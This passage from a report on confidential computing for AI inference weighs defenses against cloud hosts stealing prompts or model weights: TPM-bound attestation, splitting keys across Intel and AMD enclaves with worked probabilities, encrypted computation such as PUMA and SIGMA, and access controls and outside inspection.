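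If an attacker runs the CVM at home and forwards only the TPM requests to a cloud server, the two sets of evidence should not match. Rezabek and colleagues proved that the binding works if nobody can forge Intel's or the TPM's signatures. TEE.fail breaks that assumption. An attacker with an extracted TDX key could probably rent a genuine cloud server and put the hash of its TPM key into a forged report. To catch this, the customer also has to check that the processor named in the report belongs to the provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner signs a statement about its machines, are meant to allow this check.

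The stronger version also identifies the hypervisor. A customer who accepts only an approved hypervisor would reject a host that had started with software for tracking the tokenizer. If an attacker later exploited a bug to take over the approved hypervisor, the recorded measurements would probably not change.

The researchers estimated that the whole check takes about 0.6 seconds on Google Cloud, which is acceptable once per session. Availability is the bigger obstacle. Of the providers they compared, only Google Cloud offered everything needed for the stronger version. Microsoft's Azure supported a weaker version, in which the provider runs the software TPM and the customer relies on the provider's honesty. The protocol doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures a CVM only at launch.

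### Splitting a secret between two vendors

A customer can also avoid depending on a single processor design. To split a key K, the customer picks a random number B of the same length and computes

A = K ⊕ B

One share goes to an AMD CVM and the other to an Intel CVM. Each share alone is a random number that contains no information about K.

Suppose each vendor's TEE has a 0.1 chance of being broken. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a single cause might break both. If *c* is the chance of such a cause, and each TEE's total risk stays at 0.1, then

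P(both broken) = c + (0.1 − c)²/(1 − c)

| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that both are broken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 |

A shared cause with a chance of only 2% nearly triples the risk, and several are plausible. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD because neither company's memory encryption proves freshness or varies between writes. An operator who owns both servers can install an interposer in each. The same bug in the customer's own software or a flaw in the protocol that connects users to the CVMs could also expose both shares. The customer can remove some of these causes by renting the servers from different companies in different places.

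The two CVMs must also avoid reassembling the key. Threshold cryptography lets them jointly sign or decrypt a message, each using only its own share. This suits a service that stores keys and releases them after attestation. An attacker who could exploit only StackWarp or only the TDX import flaw would have obtained one share, which is useless without the other.

The model is harder to protect this way. The CVM and GPU that run it need the weights in plaintext, so an attacker can steal them by breaking that one machine, and the risk returns to at least 0.1. Running full copies of the model on both vendors' machines makes theft more likely, because the attacker can choose the weaker one. If each machine has an independent 0.1 chance of being broken, the chance that at least one copy is exposed is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

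### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can in principle keep prompts secret without a TEE. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. With multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the data and compute on it jointly without any of them seeing the whole. These methods would have defeated every hardware attack on prompts by a host that only tries to read data, because the servers never hold the plaintext.

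This approach is much slower than ordinary computation. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues used three servers to run a language model with 7 billion weights, and needed about five minutes to produce each token. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take almost 17 hours. *SIGMA* (2023) used GPUs and advance preparation to run a 13-billion-weight model in under a minute per token. An ordinary GPU produces many tokens a second from models of that size.

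Newer methods are faster, but the largest commercial models also have many times more weights. For now, these techniques suit small models and short calculations on very sensitive data. Multi-party computation still requires the user to trust the servers' owners not to pool their shares, though no owner can betray the user alone.

### Keeping the locks on the doors

Nearly all the attacks on CVMs begin with administrator rights on the host, and the physical ones require hands-on access to the server. Ordinary security measures make both kinds of access harder to get. A provider can require two people to approve administrator access, send logs to a system that those administrators can't change, allow only signed host software, and inspect hardware on delivery. Swidowski and colleagues recommend combining confidential computing with other security controls.

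The benefit of combining a TEE with access controls is easy to estimate for an attacker outside the provider or a single dishonest employee. Suppose the chance that a usable flaw exists is 0.1, and the chance that such a person gains control of the host is 0.05. If the two are independent, the chance of a breach is 0.005. It would be close to 0.1 with the TEE alone and 0.05 with access controls alone.

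However, these controls make customers rely on the operator's good conduct, which they buy TEEs to avoid. If the attacker is the provider, it already controls the host, so the 0.05 chance of gaining that control becomes 1. The chance of a breach is then 0.1, however good the locks and logs are. Customers usually can't see whether the provider follows its own rules.

Outside inspection answers part of this objection. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an independent organisation could certify the location, the hardware and the systems for detecting intruders, and cites Apple's approach as an example. This moves some of the trust from the operator to the inspector. Inspection helps most when the operator is honest but has thousands of employees and suppliers. Customers who fear the operator's management, or fear a government that can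 give the operator secret orders, would do better to choose another operator or keep the servers on their own premises.
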